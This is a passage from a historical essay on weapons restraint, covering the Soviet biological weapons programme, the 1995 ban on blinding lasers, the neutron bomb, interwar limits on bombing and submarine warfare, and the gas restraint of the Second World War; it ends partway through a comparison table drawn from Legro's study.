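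That judgement rests on incomplete evidence. The Soviet papers on the decision of 1969 to 1971 are still secret, and none of the officers who ran the programme has discussed it except to deny that it existed or was meant for attack. The scientists who talked did not have high enough clearance to know why the Politburo acted. Leitenberg has Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992, but they do not mention the American deception, so nobody can say how much the deception mattered. He and Zilinskas also could not determine whom the Soviet Union meant to attack, or in what circumstances. Most of the American papers are open, although neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the American decision in his memoirs.

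### The ban today

The Convention has 189 members (Prior 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). No government openly claims a right to biological weapons, and those accused of having them deny it. The US State Department has accused Russia in recent yearly reports of keeping an offensive programme. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia has withdrawn Yeltsin's admission and said that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. Russia has never opened its three main military biological institutes to foreign inspectors.

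Russia has made accusations too. In 2022 it claimed that the United States was supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, which the United States and Ukraine denied. It took the complaint to the Security Council under the Convention, the first time any member had done so. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten Council members abstained. The Convention had no neutral inspectors of its own who could have examined the laboratories and settled the matter.

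Members spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections. The administration of George W. Bush rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose American defensive research and companies' secrets. Since 2022 a working group in Geneva has been discussing verification again, as well as a proposed standing body for scientific advice. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system. Software could search trade records and satellite images for suspicious facilities, but it would have little evidence to analyze while governments keep their laboratories closed.

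On 7 December 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres told the working group that advances in AI and biotechnology were making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain. He said the Convention still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

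## Blinding lasers and the neutron bomb, held back when they were ready

The germ weapons that Nixon renounced had been in American stockpiles for years. In two other cases, governments held back a new weapon when manufacturers were ready to build it in quantity. One was a portable blinding laser, which a treaty banned in 1995. The other was the neutron bomb, a nuclear warhead that kills mainly by radiation. No treaty bans it, but it was never deployed in Europe, where its designers intended it for battlefield use.

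### Lasers and the eye

Armies have used lasers since the mid-1960s, first to measure the distance to a target and later to guide bombs. Lasers can also injure eyes because the front of the eye focuses visible and near-infrared light onto the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back. A beam too weak to hurt the skin can permanently burn the retina before a person can blink. Binoculars and gunsights make the injury worse because they gather more of the beam.

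By the 1980s American companies were building lasers that attacked enemy optics. Stingray, a 350-pound system for armoured vehicles, swept the ground ahead with a weak beam. A lens facing the beam reflects part of it, much as a cat's eyes reflect headlights, and Stingray then fired a stronger beam at the lens. The stronger beam would overload a camera, or injure the eye of a soldier looking through the lens. The Pentagon described such systems as weapons against sensors, while *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons*, a 1995 Human Rights Watch report, described them as weapons against people.

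Human Rights Watch identified ten American laser weapon programmes, most of them unknown to Congress. By some estimates they had cost more than $400 million, and the armed forces had not fully fielded any of them. The closest to being fielded was the Laser Countermeasure System, a 42-pound laser mounted on an M-16 rifle, which the Army said could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. The Army wanted about 2,500 at up to $100,000 each, and planned to give three to each infantry platoon. Special forces already had a few prototypes of a similar weapon, Dazer. In early 1995 the Marines took Saber 203, a laser meant to dazzle people temporarily, to Somalia, but senior Pentagon officials decided at the last moment not to let them dazzle anyone with it.

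China's state arms company, Norinco, was ahead in marketing blinding lasers. In late 1994 and early 1995 it displayed the ZM-87, a tripod-mounted laser, at arms fairs. Its sales leaflet said the weapon could "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. Norinco claimed it could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres, and an eye behind a magnifying sight at up to five, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995).

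### From science fiction to a treaty

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal. Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. She was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, and took part in the negotiations that followed.

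The Committee held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The first considered whether anyone was likely to mass-produce the weapons, and the second examined their physics and medical effects. The third compared blindness with other war wounds, because governments opposed to limits argued that it was better to be blind than dead. Drollette (2014) reports in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that American researchers justified the weapons similarly at the time, saying permanent blindness was no worse than napalm or bombs. Doctors and psychiatrists disagreed. Many of the wounded recover or learn to use an artificial limb, but nothing replaces sight. At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, discussed the law. They disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding, but the great majority wanted a new treaty.

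The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons, was a convenient place for a ban on blinding lasers because its members can add a protocol for each new weapon. A conference to review the convention was due to open in Vienna in September 1995. Its main subject was landmines, and only persistent pressure from Sweden made room for lasers. By the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995, 25 governments supported a laser protocol and only the United States opposed having one. The US delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties it would create for ordinary battlefield lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits to be gained", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*.

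The Red Cross sent out a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and medical and veterans' associations joined its campaign. Human Rights Watch published its list of American programmes in May. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry. The publicity led the Pentagon to begin a high-level review of its lasers.

On 31 August the Pentagon awarded a $16.8 million contract for the first 50 LCMS weapons and 25 training versions. But the next day Perry announced that the department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support a treaty against them. Human Rights Watch suspected that he had chosen the wording to protect the LCMS, since the Army described it as a weapon against optical equipment. On 5 October, however, while delegates in Vienna were settling the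 text of the treaty, his deputy ordered the Army to end the programme. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October.

### What the protocol bans and what it leaves out

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It also bars states from transferring such weapons to anyone.

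The delegates argued most about a weapon's intended purpose. The United States proposed the phrase "specifically designed", which it said would cover a weapon with several functions, one of which was to blind. France took the phrase to mean that blinding was the weapon's only purpose, while Britain preferred "primarily". The Red Cross persuaded them to write the American explanation into the text, so a state cannot escape the ban by giving a blinding laser a second function.

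The ban does not cover accidental blinding. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers could face war crimes charges if their range-finders happened to blind someone. A German delegate replied that they should worry about the victims, not about possible war criminals. The compromise requires states to take "all feasible precautions", including training, but accepts that blinding will sometimes happen as a side effect. China was selling the ZM-87 but asked for stricter wording than one German draft, because the draft would not have covered a soldier who blinded people on his own initiative.

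The protocol doesn't cover dazzling lasers either, because their effect is meant to be temporary. Several eye specialists doubted that anyone could build a weapon that only dazzles, since a beam bright enough to dazzle at long range can blind at short range. The protocol also treats blindness as incidental if it results from a legitimate attack on optical equipment. In Doswald-Beck's sensible but non-binding interpretation, this can't excuse firing at someone who is using binoculars, because the beam affects only the person's eyes.

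Ten states wanted to prohibit production as well. Four objected that this would need inspections, which the conference had no time to negotiate. Austria proposed that members at least consult one another about suspected breaches, but this also lapsed.

Within weeks, a US Army lawyer interpreted the protocol as a ban on mass blinding that left soldiers free to blind individuals. Peters (1996), who had attended the conference for Human Rights Watch, describes the lawyer's memorandum in *Blinding Laser Weapons* as a sign of how an army might try to get around the treaty. Perry rejected the interpretation in May 1996, after members of Congress wrote to him about it.

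The protocol came into force on 30 July 1998. The United States joined in 2009, and about 110 states, including China and Russia, now belong. Norinco seems to have taken the ZM-87 off the market by 1996. No army appears to have fielded a weapon built to blind since then, but dazzlers have become common. Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) criticized the Pentagon because, after cancelling several blinding lasers, it was modifying others for use as dazzlers. American troops in Iraq later used dazzlers to stop drivers at checkpoints.

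Governments also accuse one another of aiming lasers at crews in peacetime. The United States complained in 2018 that lasers from near a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured two American airmen, which China denied. In February 2023 the Philippines said a Chinese coastguard ship had temporarily blinded sailors with a laser. Germany accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at a surveillance aircraft over the Red Sea in July 2025, and Britain said a Russian ship had shone lasers at British pilots that November. None of these governments reported lasting blindness. The protocol has not kept lasers away from people's eyes, but states still seem unwilling to be caught blinding anyone permanently.

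### One forecast with two effects

Few people said outright that armies were bound to adopt blinding lasers, but some American officers came close. Brigadier General Jack Nix of the Army's infantry school told a conference in February 1994 that the threat of "directed energy warfare" (the use of lasers and other beams as weapons) "will not go away", and that the Army must keep developing lasers. The Marine Corps wrote of a "rapidly emerging threat" to its men's eyes and proposed to buy a laser of its own to counter it. Human Rights Watch took this fatalism seriously enough to argue that the existence of ten laser programmes did not mean "the cat is out of the bag".

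Human Rights Watch also suggested that the fear could be self-fulfilling, because exaggerated ideas of enemy lasers were leading the Pentagon to pay for smaller and cheaper components that could make the feared weapons possible. The evidence that the threat was exaggerated is mixed. The Pentagon said in 1987 that a laser on a Soviet ship had impaired an American co-pilot's sight for ten minutes. Two specialists doubted the account, partly because nobody else in the aircraft reported seeing a bright light. But there were four more incidents with Soviet ships in late 1989, one of which injured a crew member's sight. The Army also had reasons to want the LCMS even without a threat from enemy lasers, since it could find and disable gunsights. Fear of foreign lasers probably explains the Marines' request better than it explains the Army's.

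Campaigners for a ban predicted the same spread, but Human Rights Watch, for one, expected rapid proliferation only "if steps are not taken soon". The ZM-87 made this forecast believable. Doswald-Beck recalls that the weapon's appearance seemed discouraging at first but ended the indifference of ministries that had expected such weapons only in the distant future, if ever. The forecast thus helped to cause the ban that was meant to prevent proliferation. This is a more convincing self-negating prophecy than Kennedy's, because the steps from the published warnings to the Pentagon's review and change of policy took only four months and are documented.

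It is less certain whether blinding lasers would have spread without the ban. American developers had worked for two decades without getting one into regular service. A treaty was also easy to reach because it left armies every laser they used daily. American troops, who relied more than most on sights and night-vision equipment, had a lot to lose if cheap blinding lasers became common. And when the landmine talks in Vienna broke down, the laser protocol was the conference's one success.

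### How a neutron bomb works

The neutron bomb, or enhanced radiation warhead, is a very small hydrogen bomb. A fission explosion sets off the fusion of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which releases very fast neutrons. In most hydrogen bombs, a uranium casing absorbs many of the neutrons and adds to the explosion. A neutron bomb omits this casing so that the neutrons escape. They pass through a tank's steel armour more easily than blast or heat does, and they destroy living cells. A one-kiloton neutron warhead could kill a tank's crew at about the same distance as a ten-kiloton fission warhead.

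This appealed to NATO because the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance, had many more tanks in Europe. NATO planned to use nuclear weapons if it could not stop an invasion by other means, and much of the fighting would have taken place among the towns of West Germany. Neutron warheads for the short-range Lance missile and for heavy artillery would have let NATO attack the tanks with less damage to the towns. Supporters thought this made NATO's threat more believable, as the Heritage Foundation's *Neutron Weapons and the Credibility of NATO Defense* explains. Critics feared that a weapon that seemed easier to control would tempt commanders to use it early, making a larger nuclear war more likely. Newspapers reported that the bomb would kill people while preserving buildings, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb*. This was exaggerated, since even a one-kiloton blast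 would flatten buildings within a few hundred metres.

American physicists had the idea for the neutron bomb in 1958. A first version, for interceptor missiles that defended against nuclear attack, entered service in October 1975 without scandal. The next day, the House of Representatives voted to close the missile-defence system because of its cost and doubts that it worked.

### Carter's deferral

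On 6 June 1977 the journalist Walter Pincus reported in the Washington Post that the budget contained money for a "neutron killer warhead". Retired American diplomats recall, in interviews collected by the oral history archive ADST, that the weapon had already appeared in scientific and military journals and in the budget of the agency that ran the weapons laboratories. But President Carter, who had promised in January to work towards the elimination of nuclear weapons, had not known about it.

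Protests spread quickly in western Europe. Egon Bahr, a leading figure in West Germany's governing Social Democratic Party, called the weapon a symbol of perverted thinking, and more than a million people in the Netherlands signed a petition against it. Soviet propaganda called it the "perfect capitalist bomb" because it killed people and spared property. The CIA later documented how Moscow had used disinformation to encourage the movement. In December 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both renounce the weapon, and threatened to build it if the Americans did. He admitted a year later that his country had tested one long before. The Soviet campaign doesn't show that the protesters were insincere, since West Germans already knew the warheads would explode in their country.

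Carter was willing to build the warheads if European governments publicly promised to accept them. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, wanted the Americans to decide on production alone, and did not want West Germany to be the only country to take the weapons. Each leader waited for the other to accept the blame. By late March 1978 Carter was inclined to cancel the weapon. Schmidt then sent him an urgent cable, and Carter's advisers used German anxiety to make him reconsider, according to *Carter and the Neutron Bomb*, an April television broadcast by The MacNeil/Lehrer Report.

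In *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*, Carter (1978) announced on 7 April that he had decided "to defer production" of the neutron bomb. He said his final decision would depend partly on Soviet restraint in building and deploying arms. Meanwhile, the Pentagon would modernise the Lance warhead and the eight-inch artillery shell so that the neutron parts could be installed later.

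Historians have usually attributed the deferral to Carter's conscience or to European resistance. Viola (2015), in *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, a dissertation based on declassified papers, argues instead that Carter feared using the warhead would lead to an all-out nuclear war and thought its military advantage was too small to justify the risk. But he did not stop the work. The United States made the warhead's components between 1978 and 1980 without assembling them. In March 1980 Carter told Franz Josef Strauss, the leader of Bavaria, that "we are still building the neutron bomb".

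In August 1981 President Reagan ordered full production of neutron weapons. *China and the Neutron Bomb*, a paper from Stanford University, notes that his government kept the finished weapons in the United States to limit opposition in Europe. They would have had to cross the Atlantic in a crisis to be of any use. They lost their purpose when the Warsaw Pact collapsed, and in September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range missiles, including the neutron weapons.

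### France and China

France announced a successful neutron bomb test in June 1980 and postponed a decision on production. In 1986, under pressure at home and abroad, it shelved the weapon.

China's programme is a better example of how a state can develop a weapon because others have it and still not deploy it. Ray (2015) reconstructs the programme's history from memoirs, technical papers and the Chinese press in *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"*, a study for the US National Defense University. In the summer of 1977, Soviet broadcasters demanded to know why Beijing was silent about the American neutron bomb. General Zhang Aiping, who ran China's strategic weapons programmes, answered that September with a poem in the People's Daily, in which he declared that "neutron bombs are not difficult". Chinese scientists began work on the weapon that year.

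Some of them objected. Huang Zuqia, a leading neutron physicist, argued that the weapon had limited uses and would not work well against tanks with special armour. Others worried that it would delay their most urgent task, making smaller warheads for long-range missiles. To avoid this, they combined the two projects, since both needed a miniature fission trigger. Zhang remained enthusiastic, and in 1980 he told an American physicist, "We need to bowl neutron bombs over the Soviet border."

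China carried out five related tests between 1982 and 1984, the last of which proved the main principles. Then it stopped testing for 30 months. Soviet forces were busy in Afghanistan, Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping expected at least ten years of peace, and Zhang retired in 1985. In 1986 the scientists warned that a treaty banning nuclear tests might soon prevent them from finishing any of their designs. The leadership funded them, and they tested a complete neutron bomb on 29 September 1988. Ray found no evidence that China ever deployed it. Liu Huaqiu, an official who had worked on the tests, wrote in 1988 that China did not need neutron bombs but should master the technology and keep it as a "technology reserve".

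### A rule about matching rivals

Almost nobody in Washington or western Europe called the neutron bomb inevitable. Carter, Schmidt and the protesters all treated it as something governments could refuse, and Brezhnev's threat to build it was conditional. The closest thing to an inevitability claim came from Deng, who told staff at China's nuclear weapons laboratory during a visit in 1966, "What others have already done, we also must do." Two senior figures in the programme recalled this years later when they explained why China had developed a new generation of warheads. Deng's statement is a rule rather than a forecast, but it has the same effect on a scientist, because it leaves nothing to decide once a rival has the technology.

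The rule probably did affect behaviour. Ray thinks that Soviet alarm and the wish to match advanced powers made the neutron bomb more attractive to Chinese leaders. Carter's deferral did not stop them. They criticised it and did most of their testing afterwards, which supports the claim that one country's restraint does not restrain others.

But the rule required only that China be able to build the bomb. Deployment was a separate decision, and China, France and the United States all held back from it, although none had promised the others it would. A prediction that a weapon will spread can therefore be right about development but wrong about deployment, so anyone testing an inevitability claim carefully has to specify which they mean.

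Other factors explain why China held back its neutron bomb at least as well as any norm against the weapon does. China had promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but neutron bombs are most useful for stopping an invasion by conventional forces. Its northern border was so sparsely populated that sparing towns hardly mattered. The bombs also needed scarce plutonium and tritium, and the Soviet threat was fading by the time the design was complete.

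### What the armed forces said beforehand

Sceptics can reply that both weapons were easy to give up because they added so little. After the LCMS laser was cancelled, a Pentagon spokesman said that it was of little real value and that its backpack was so heavy that a soldier could carry nothing else, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*. But officials who have just given up a weapon have a reason to belittle it. Human Rights Watch also argued that the lasers had little military use, but it too had a reason to say so.

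Officers' earlier statements are more mixed. Army studies in the early 1980s called laser weapons "highly effective force multipliers". In 1994 Nix thought lasers would be "very valuable" in peacekeeping and similar missions that call for minimum force. The Marines ranked their proposed laser fourteenth of 29 kinds of equipment they needed for close combat. As late as July 1995 an assistant secretary of the Army wrote that the LCMS would give soldiers who arrive first in a conflict "a significant tactical advantage". *Optical warfare*, an article in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that units that tried Stingray also reported favorably on it. One observer in the article blames public stigma for the end of the LCMS.

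There were doubts before the decision too. Soldiers who tested the LCMS in 1994 complained of its weight. The Army still had no tactics for it by the following summer, and requested no money for Stingray in its 1996 budget. None of the experts at the Red Cross meetings had called such weapons essential. The whole LCMS programme would have cost $275 million, about 0.1 per cent of one year's defence budget. Some officers wanted the lasers, but no service was prepared to fight hard for them, so the sceptics are largely right about this case.

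They are less right about the neutron bomb. The Army's artillery branch had planned for years to modernise the Lance missile, President Ford had approved the neutron version, and the United States had presented it to NATO in 1976. General Alexander Haig, NATO's supreme commander, publicly supported it. Carter wrote to Congress in July 1977 that it would help to deter an attack. He came to doubt this during the protests, so we can't easily separate his military judgement from his political troubles. In China, the minister of defence wanted the weapon, but some of the scientists who had to build it did not.

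Both weapons were easier to give up than these opinions suggest because armies had other ways to do the same job. A soldier without an LCMS could still shoot at an enemy looking through binoculars. NATO already had about 7,000 American nuclear weapons in Europe, and the Lance missile kept its ordinary warhead. These cases are weaker evidence about a technology that does something no older method can, such as AI targeting.

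### A ban and a decision not to deploy

Carter's deferral lasted a little over three years, and Reagan needed nobody's permission to reverse it. A president who wanted to use blinding lasers would first have to withdraw from the protocol, which takes a year's notice and would reveal his intention to every other member. In the terms of the assurance game, a ban also lowers each state's estimate of the probability that a rival will adopt the weapon. Carter's statement did little to lower that estimate, because he had openly kept the option to build the bomb and was making its parts.

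But a treaty is not always stronger than a policy. The protocol does not ban designing, making or storing blinding lasers, and it has no inspectors. A Pentagon order ended the LCMS eight days before the conference adopted the protocol. The United States also destroyed its neutron warheads, though no treaty required it, once it no longer needed them to stop Soviet tanks.

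## Bombing, submarine warfare and armed drones, where limits gave way

Governments banned bombing from the air before they could do much of it, as they later did with blinding lasers. Russia proposed the ban in December 1898, when armies had used balloons only on a small scale, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. In July 1899 a peace conference at The Hague adopted a declaration against dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. It ran for five years and applied only to wars between states that had joined, according to the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1)*. An American delegate, Captain William Crozier, had asked for the time limit. He argued that nobody could yet aim a bomb from a balloon, but that better aircraft might one day hit a chosen target and so shorten battles.

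The declaration lapsed in September 1905, according to Verdragenbank's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. Governments renewed it in 1907, to last until the end of a third peace conference (FCDO, *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons*, 1910). The First World War prevented that conference, so the renewed ban never formally expired. But France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia had not signed it. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman positions in Libya, and during the war both sides bombed cities.

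Delegates tried again at the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932. They discussed limiting the size of aircraft, banning the bombing of civilians and banning bombing altogether.

### Baldwin's speech

Stanley Baldwin, twice prime minister and by then a senior member of a coalition cabinet, told the House of Commons on 10 November 1932 that the Geneva talks had reduced him to despair (Baldwin, 1932, *A Fear for the Future*). He asked his listeners to imagine defending a town. The defenders would have to search sectors of up to hundreds of cubic miles, which might be full of cloud, for aircraft flying at 20,000 feet or higher. No country had enough fighters for that, he said, so "the bomber will always get through". He argued that the only defence was to attack, which meant killing "more women and children more quickly than the enemy".

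He also predicted that no agreement against bombing would hold. "We have never known mankind to go back on a new invention," he said. A man with his back to the wall would use any weapon he had, whatever he had promised. In the First World War, Britain had condemned the use of gas and the bombing of towns, and had soon done both. Countries that had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925 against gas were now teaching their people how to survive a gas attack.

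But near the end he told the House that mankind had resolved not to use some terrible instruments, and that he knew of at least three inventions proposed in the last war that nobody had used. He wanted to abolish the world's air forces if that was possible. Since airliners could carry bombs, this would also mean controlling civil aviation, and a week later the government proposed an international study of how to do it, according to Hansard (1933). He warned that fear of bombing was more likely to make people want more weapons than to deter them from war, but he still thought the public should hear his message.

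Advocates of air power often borrowed Baldwin's words to argue that bombers would win wars, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2008). Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019), by a historian who searched the press of the time, cites a writer who responded to the phrase by demanding an air force strong enough to make any attack unprofitable. The historian had expected most uses of the phrase to be like this, and was surprised by how long it took him to find one. Winston Churchill complained in March 1933 that the speech had caused alarm without offering a solution (Papers Past's *Discussion in the House of Commons*).

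### What Britain built

The speech cannot have started Britain's preference for bombers, because in 1923 the government had already planned a home air force of 35 bomber and 17 fighter squadrons. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force for most of the 1920s, taught that bombing's effect on morale outweighed its physical effect by twenty to one. Baldwin was repeating what his air advisers had believed for years. When he announced 41 new squadrons in July 1934, the government again gave most of the money to bombers, but by then Hitler was rearming Germany.

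The speech did not wreck the Geneva talks either. In March 1933 Britain proposed to abolish bombing, but it wanted an exception for "police purposes" in remote regions, where it was bombing rebels in its empire. France would not shrink its air force while it feared Germany, and Germany walked out in October. The conference petered out in 1934.

The claim had a clearer effect on air defence, because it provoked people to disprove it. In the summer of 1934 an Air Ministry official, A. P. Rowe, warned that Britain would probably lose the next war unless scientists found a new way to defend it. That August the physicist Frederick Lindemann complained to The Times that MPs assumed there could be no defence against bombers. He agreed that none existed yet, but thought it "profoundly improbable" that none could be devised. The ministry set up a scientific committee under Henry Tizard, which first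 met in January 1935. Within a month the engineer Robert Watson-Watt had shown that a bomber reflected enough of a radio signal for a receiver miles away to detect it.

Radar invalidated the main assumption in Baldwin's calculation, that fighters had to search hundreds of cubic miles, because controllers on the ground could now tell them where to go. At the end of 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister responsible for coordinating defence, persuaded the cabinet to put fighters before bombers. He argued that Britain needed above all to avoid losing quickly, and fighters were also much cheaper.

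German bombers suffered such heavy losses in daylight in the summer of 1940 that by October they were attacking mainly at night. Baldwin's claim that the bomber would always get through was still nearly true at night. More than 400 bombers attacked Coventry on 14 November 1940, and the Germans lost one. Three years later German fighters and guns shot down 60 of the 291 American bombers that set out for the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt. The Americans stopped sending bombers deep into Germany until they had fighters with enough range to escort them. By 1945 bombing had killed hundreds of thousands of Germans.

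Defences could therefore inflict heavy losses on bombers and sometimes stop the bombing for months, but enough aircraft got through to destroy cities. Officials had been far more wrong about how many people bombing would kill. In 1937 they expected a German air offensive to kill 600,000 people in Britain in sixty days, but bombs killed about 60,000 there in the whole war. The exaggerated estimate gave ministers one more reason to avoid war over Czechoslovakia in 1938.

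### How the limit on bombing ended

At the start of World War II, Britain and Germany agreed not to bomb undefended civilians and cities. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) describes how each side reacted when the other broke a limit.

On the night of 11 May 1940 British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach, possibly without the cabinet's approval, and on 15 May the cabinet approved a wider offensive. Germany did not retaliate. Hitler reportedly thought that someone had lost his head, or that the air force had acted on its own. On 24 August twelve German bombers looking for aircraft factories and oil refineries flew too far and hit London instead, killing four people. Hitler was furious and sent the crews to the infantry. Churchill, now prime minister, called for retaliation the next day, and about 100 bombers set out for Berlin. He had probably guessed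 that the raid on London was an accident, and he had been asking about bombing Berlin since July.

Jeffrey Legro, a political scientist, explains the difference by what the two air forces had prepared for. The Luftwaffe had prepared mainly to support armies, while the RAF had spent twenty years preparing to attack the enemy's homeland. After the fall of France, the RAF's bombers were Churchill's most readily available means of hitting Germany. Before the war he had doubted that bombing civilians could bring victory, but in July 1940 he wrote that he could see no other "way through".

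This is the best case for calling the claim self-fulfilling. People who believed that bombers would decide the next war built them and trained crews to attack cities, and a government in trouble then used them. But Trenchard's belief was the one that mattered, and it would have shaped the RAF even if Baldwin had never spoken. Germany had also bombed Warsaw in 1939 and Rotterdam in May 1940, although historians still dispute whether those raids broke the rules. With a different RAF, the bombing of German cities would probably have come later and been smaller, but it is much harder to believe that such a long war would have spared cities altogether.

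### The submarine rules

A submarine that surfaces to stop a merchant ship gives up its main protection. The naval treaty that the major powers signed in London in 1930 nevertheless required it to do so. A submarine could sink a merchant ship only after putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats did not count as a place of safety unless land, another ship or calm weather made them safe. The powers reaffirmed these rules in 1936, and Germany accepted them too.

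Germany broke the rules on the day Britain declared war, although Hitler had ordered his submarine captains to obey them because he hoped to avoid a long conflict with Britain and any conflict with the United States. On the evening of 3 September 1939, Fritz-Julius Lemp, commanding U-30, sank the passenger liner Athenia north-west of Ireland, killing 112 people. Lemp said he had mistaken her for an armed cruiser zigzagging without lights, but she was not zigzagging, her lights were on, and he had come close enough to see that she had no guns. When the news reached Berlin, only Karl Dönitz, who had trained the crews, thought one of his captains might well have done it.

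Britain believed the sinking was deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which violated the spirit of the rules. German officers cited those measures when they asked for permission to attack freely. By October German submarines were sinking British merchant ships largely without restriction, though Britain did not do the same to German ships until the spring of 1940. In December 1939 the British submarine Salmon sighted the German liner Bremen 2,000 yards away. The Salmon's captain surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the rules required, and a German aircraft chased him off. The Bremen was carrying troops, so he could lawfully have sunk the ship.

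The United States went to war in 1917 partly because German submarines were sinking merchant ships without warning. At 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, sent the order "Execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare" (HistoryNet, *Execute Against Japan*). Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor less than five hours earlier (Texas A&M University Press, 2009).

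Joel Ira Holwitt's *Execute against Japan* (2009), a history by a US Navy submariner, traces the thinking that led the Navy to abandon such an old principle in an afternoon. According to a journal review of the book, the Navy had drafted and redrafted War Plan Orange, its plan for fighting Japan, since 1906, and had grown increasingly certain that such a war would be a long one of attrition. Its submarines had the range for the Pacific, although their designers had not meant them mainly to hunt merchant ships. *'Execute Against Japan' in 'Pitiless Maritime War'* (Doughty, 2016) recounts an internal debate in 1941 in which the Naval War College and experienced submariners argued for unrestricted warfare. Officers kept the decision from civilian policymakers, and Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the fleet in the Philippines, gave his submarines their orders before Stark's went out. StrategyPage's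 *Book Review* credits Holwitt with refuting the common view that the policy was only a response to Pearl Harbor.

Starrett's *Whatever Sinks Your Boat* goes further and calls the change "practically" a military coup against the country's treaty obligations. That is too strong, since no civilian leader reversed the order once it was known within the government. Congress had also retreated from the old principle in the 1930s, when it kept American ships out of war zones instead of defending their right to sail there.

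These planners expected a war with Japan, and the expectation gave them time to prepare. Japan was an island country that had to import its oil and much of its food, so the Americans gained by breaking the rules whatever Japan did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The planners therefore did not need to believe that Japan would attack merchant ships. Japanese submarines concentrated on warships, while American submarines sank about 4.8 million tons of Japanese merchant shipping. Peifer, a historian of naval warfare, considers the American campaign the more effective of the war's two great submarine campaigns.

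After the war Dönitz stood trial at Nuremberg, partly for waging unrestricted submarine warfare. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, told the tribunal that the United States had done the same from its first day in the war. The judges found that Dönitz had broken the rules but did not add to his sentence for it.

### The gas war that did not come

Baldwin had cited the preparations against gas as evidence that treaties fail. By the Munich crisis of 1938, the British government had about 38 million gas masks ready for civilians. Many soldiers shared his expectation that gas would be used, and a British review of July 1939 concluded that chemical troops would do more in a future war than they had in the last one.

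Britain and Germany had promised each other not to use gas first, and neither used it against the other in battle. (Germany did use poison gas to murder millions of people, most of them Jews, in its extermination camps.) This restraint held through several incidents that could have ended it. Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jasło in September 1939, killing some Germans. The German command assumed, correctly, that Poland's leaders had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the attack as propaganda. In the summer of 1941, German units reported five Soviet gas attacks. Their commanders decided the evidence was inadequate, although twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds.

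In December 1943 German aircraft hit the John Harvey, an American supply ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs, in the Italian harbour of Bari. The gas spread through the water and over the town. The disaster killed soldiers and about 1,000 civilians, many of them through contamination. The Allies censored the news and told doctors to describe the injuries only in general terms. During the fighting at Anzio, a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical weapons, and a cloud drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told the German commander that it was an accident, and the German commander believed him.

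The forecast of a gas war changed what governments did, mostly in ways that made one less likely. Gas worked best as a surprise, according to General Hermann Ochsner, who led Germany's chemical warfare troops. There was much less to gain from using it against an enemy that had masks and could reply with gas of its own. The forecast was only partly a self-negating prophecy, because officials had expected to have to live through a gas war and few of them thought their preparations would prevent it.

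### Legro's comparison

Submarines, bombing and gas make an unusually good comparison because governments between the world wars condemned all three as inhumane but thought all three militarily useful. Legro studied two countries in a single war, so differences in the stakes cannot explain why the limits on gas held while those on submarines and bombing gave way. He compared four theories across seven episodes.

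One theory, which he takes from the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz, is that confusion in battle causes unforeseeable accidents. Another is the security dilemma, which in wartime tempts each side to strike first. According to the usual theory of military organisations, all of them prefer attack and resist restraint. Legro's own theory is that each service has a culture, a set of beliefs about the right way to fight, which affects both the accidents it has and how it interprets the enemy's.

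| | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| **Submarine attacks on merchant ships** | Central to the submarine service; broke the limit at once | The navy prized battleships; kept the limit until spring 1940 |
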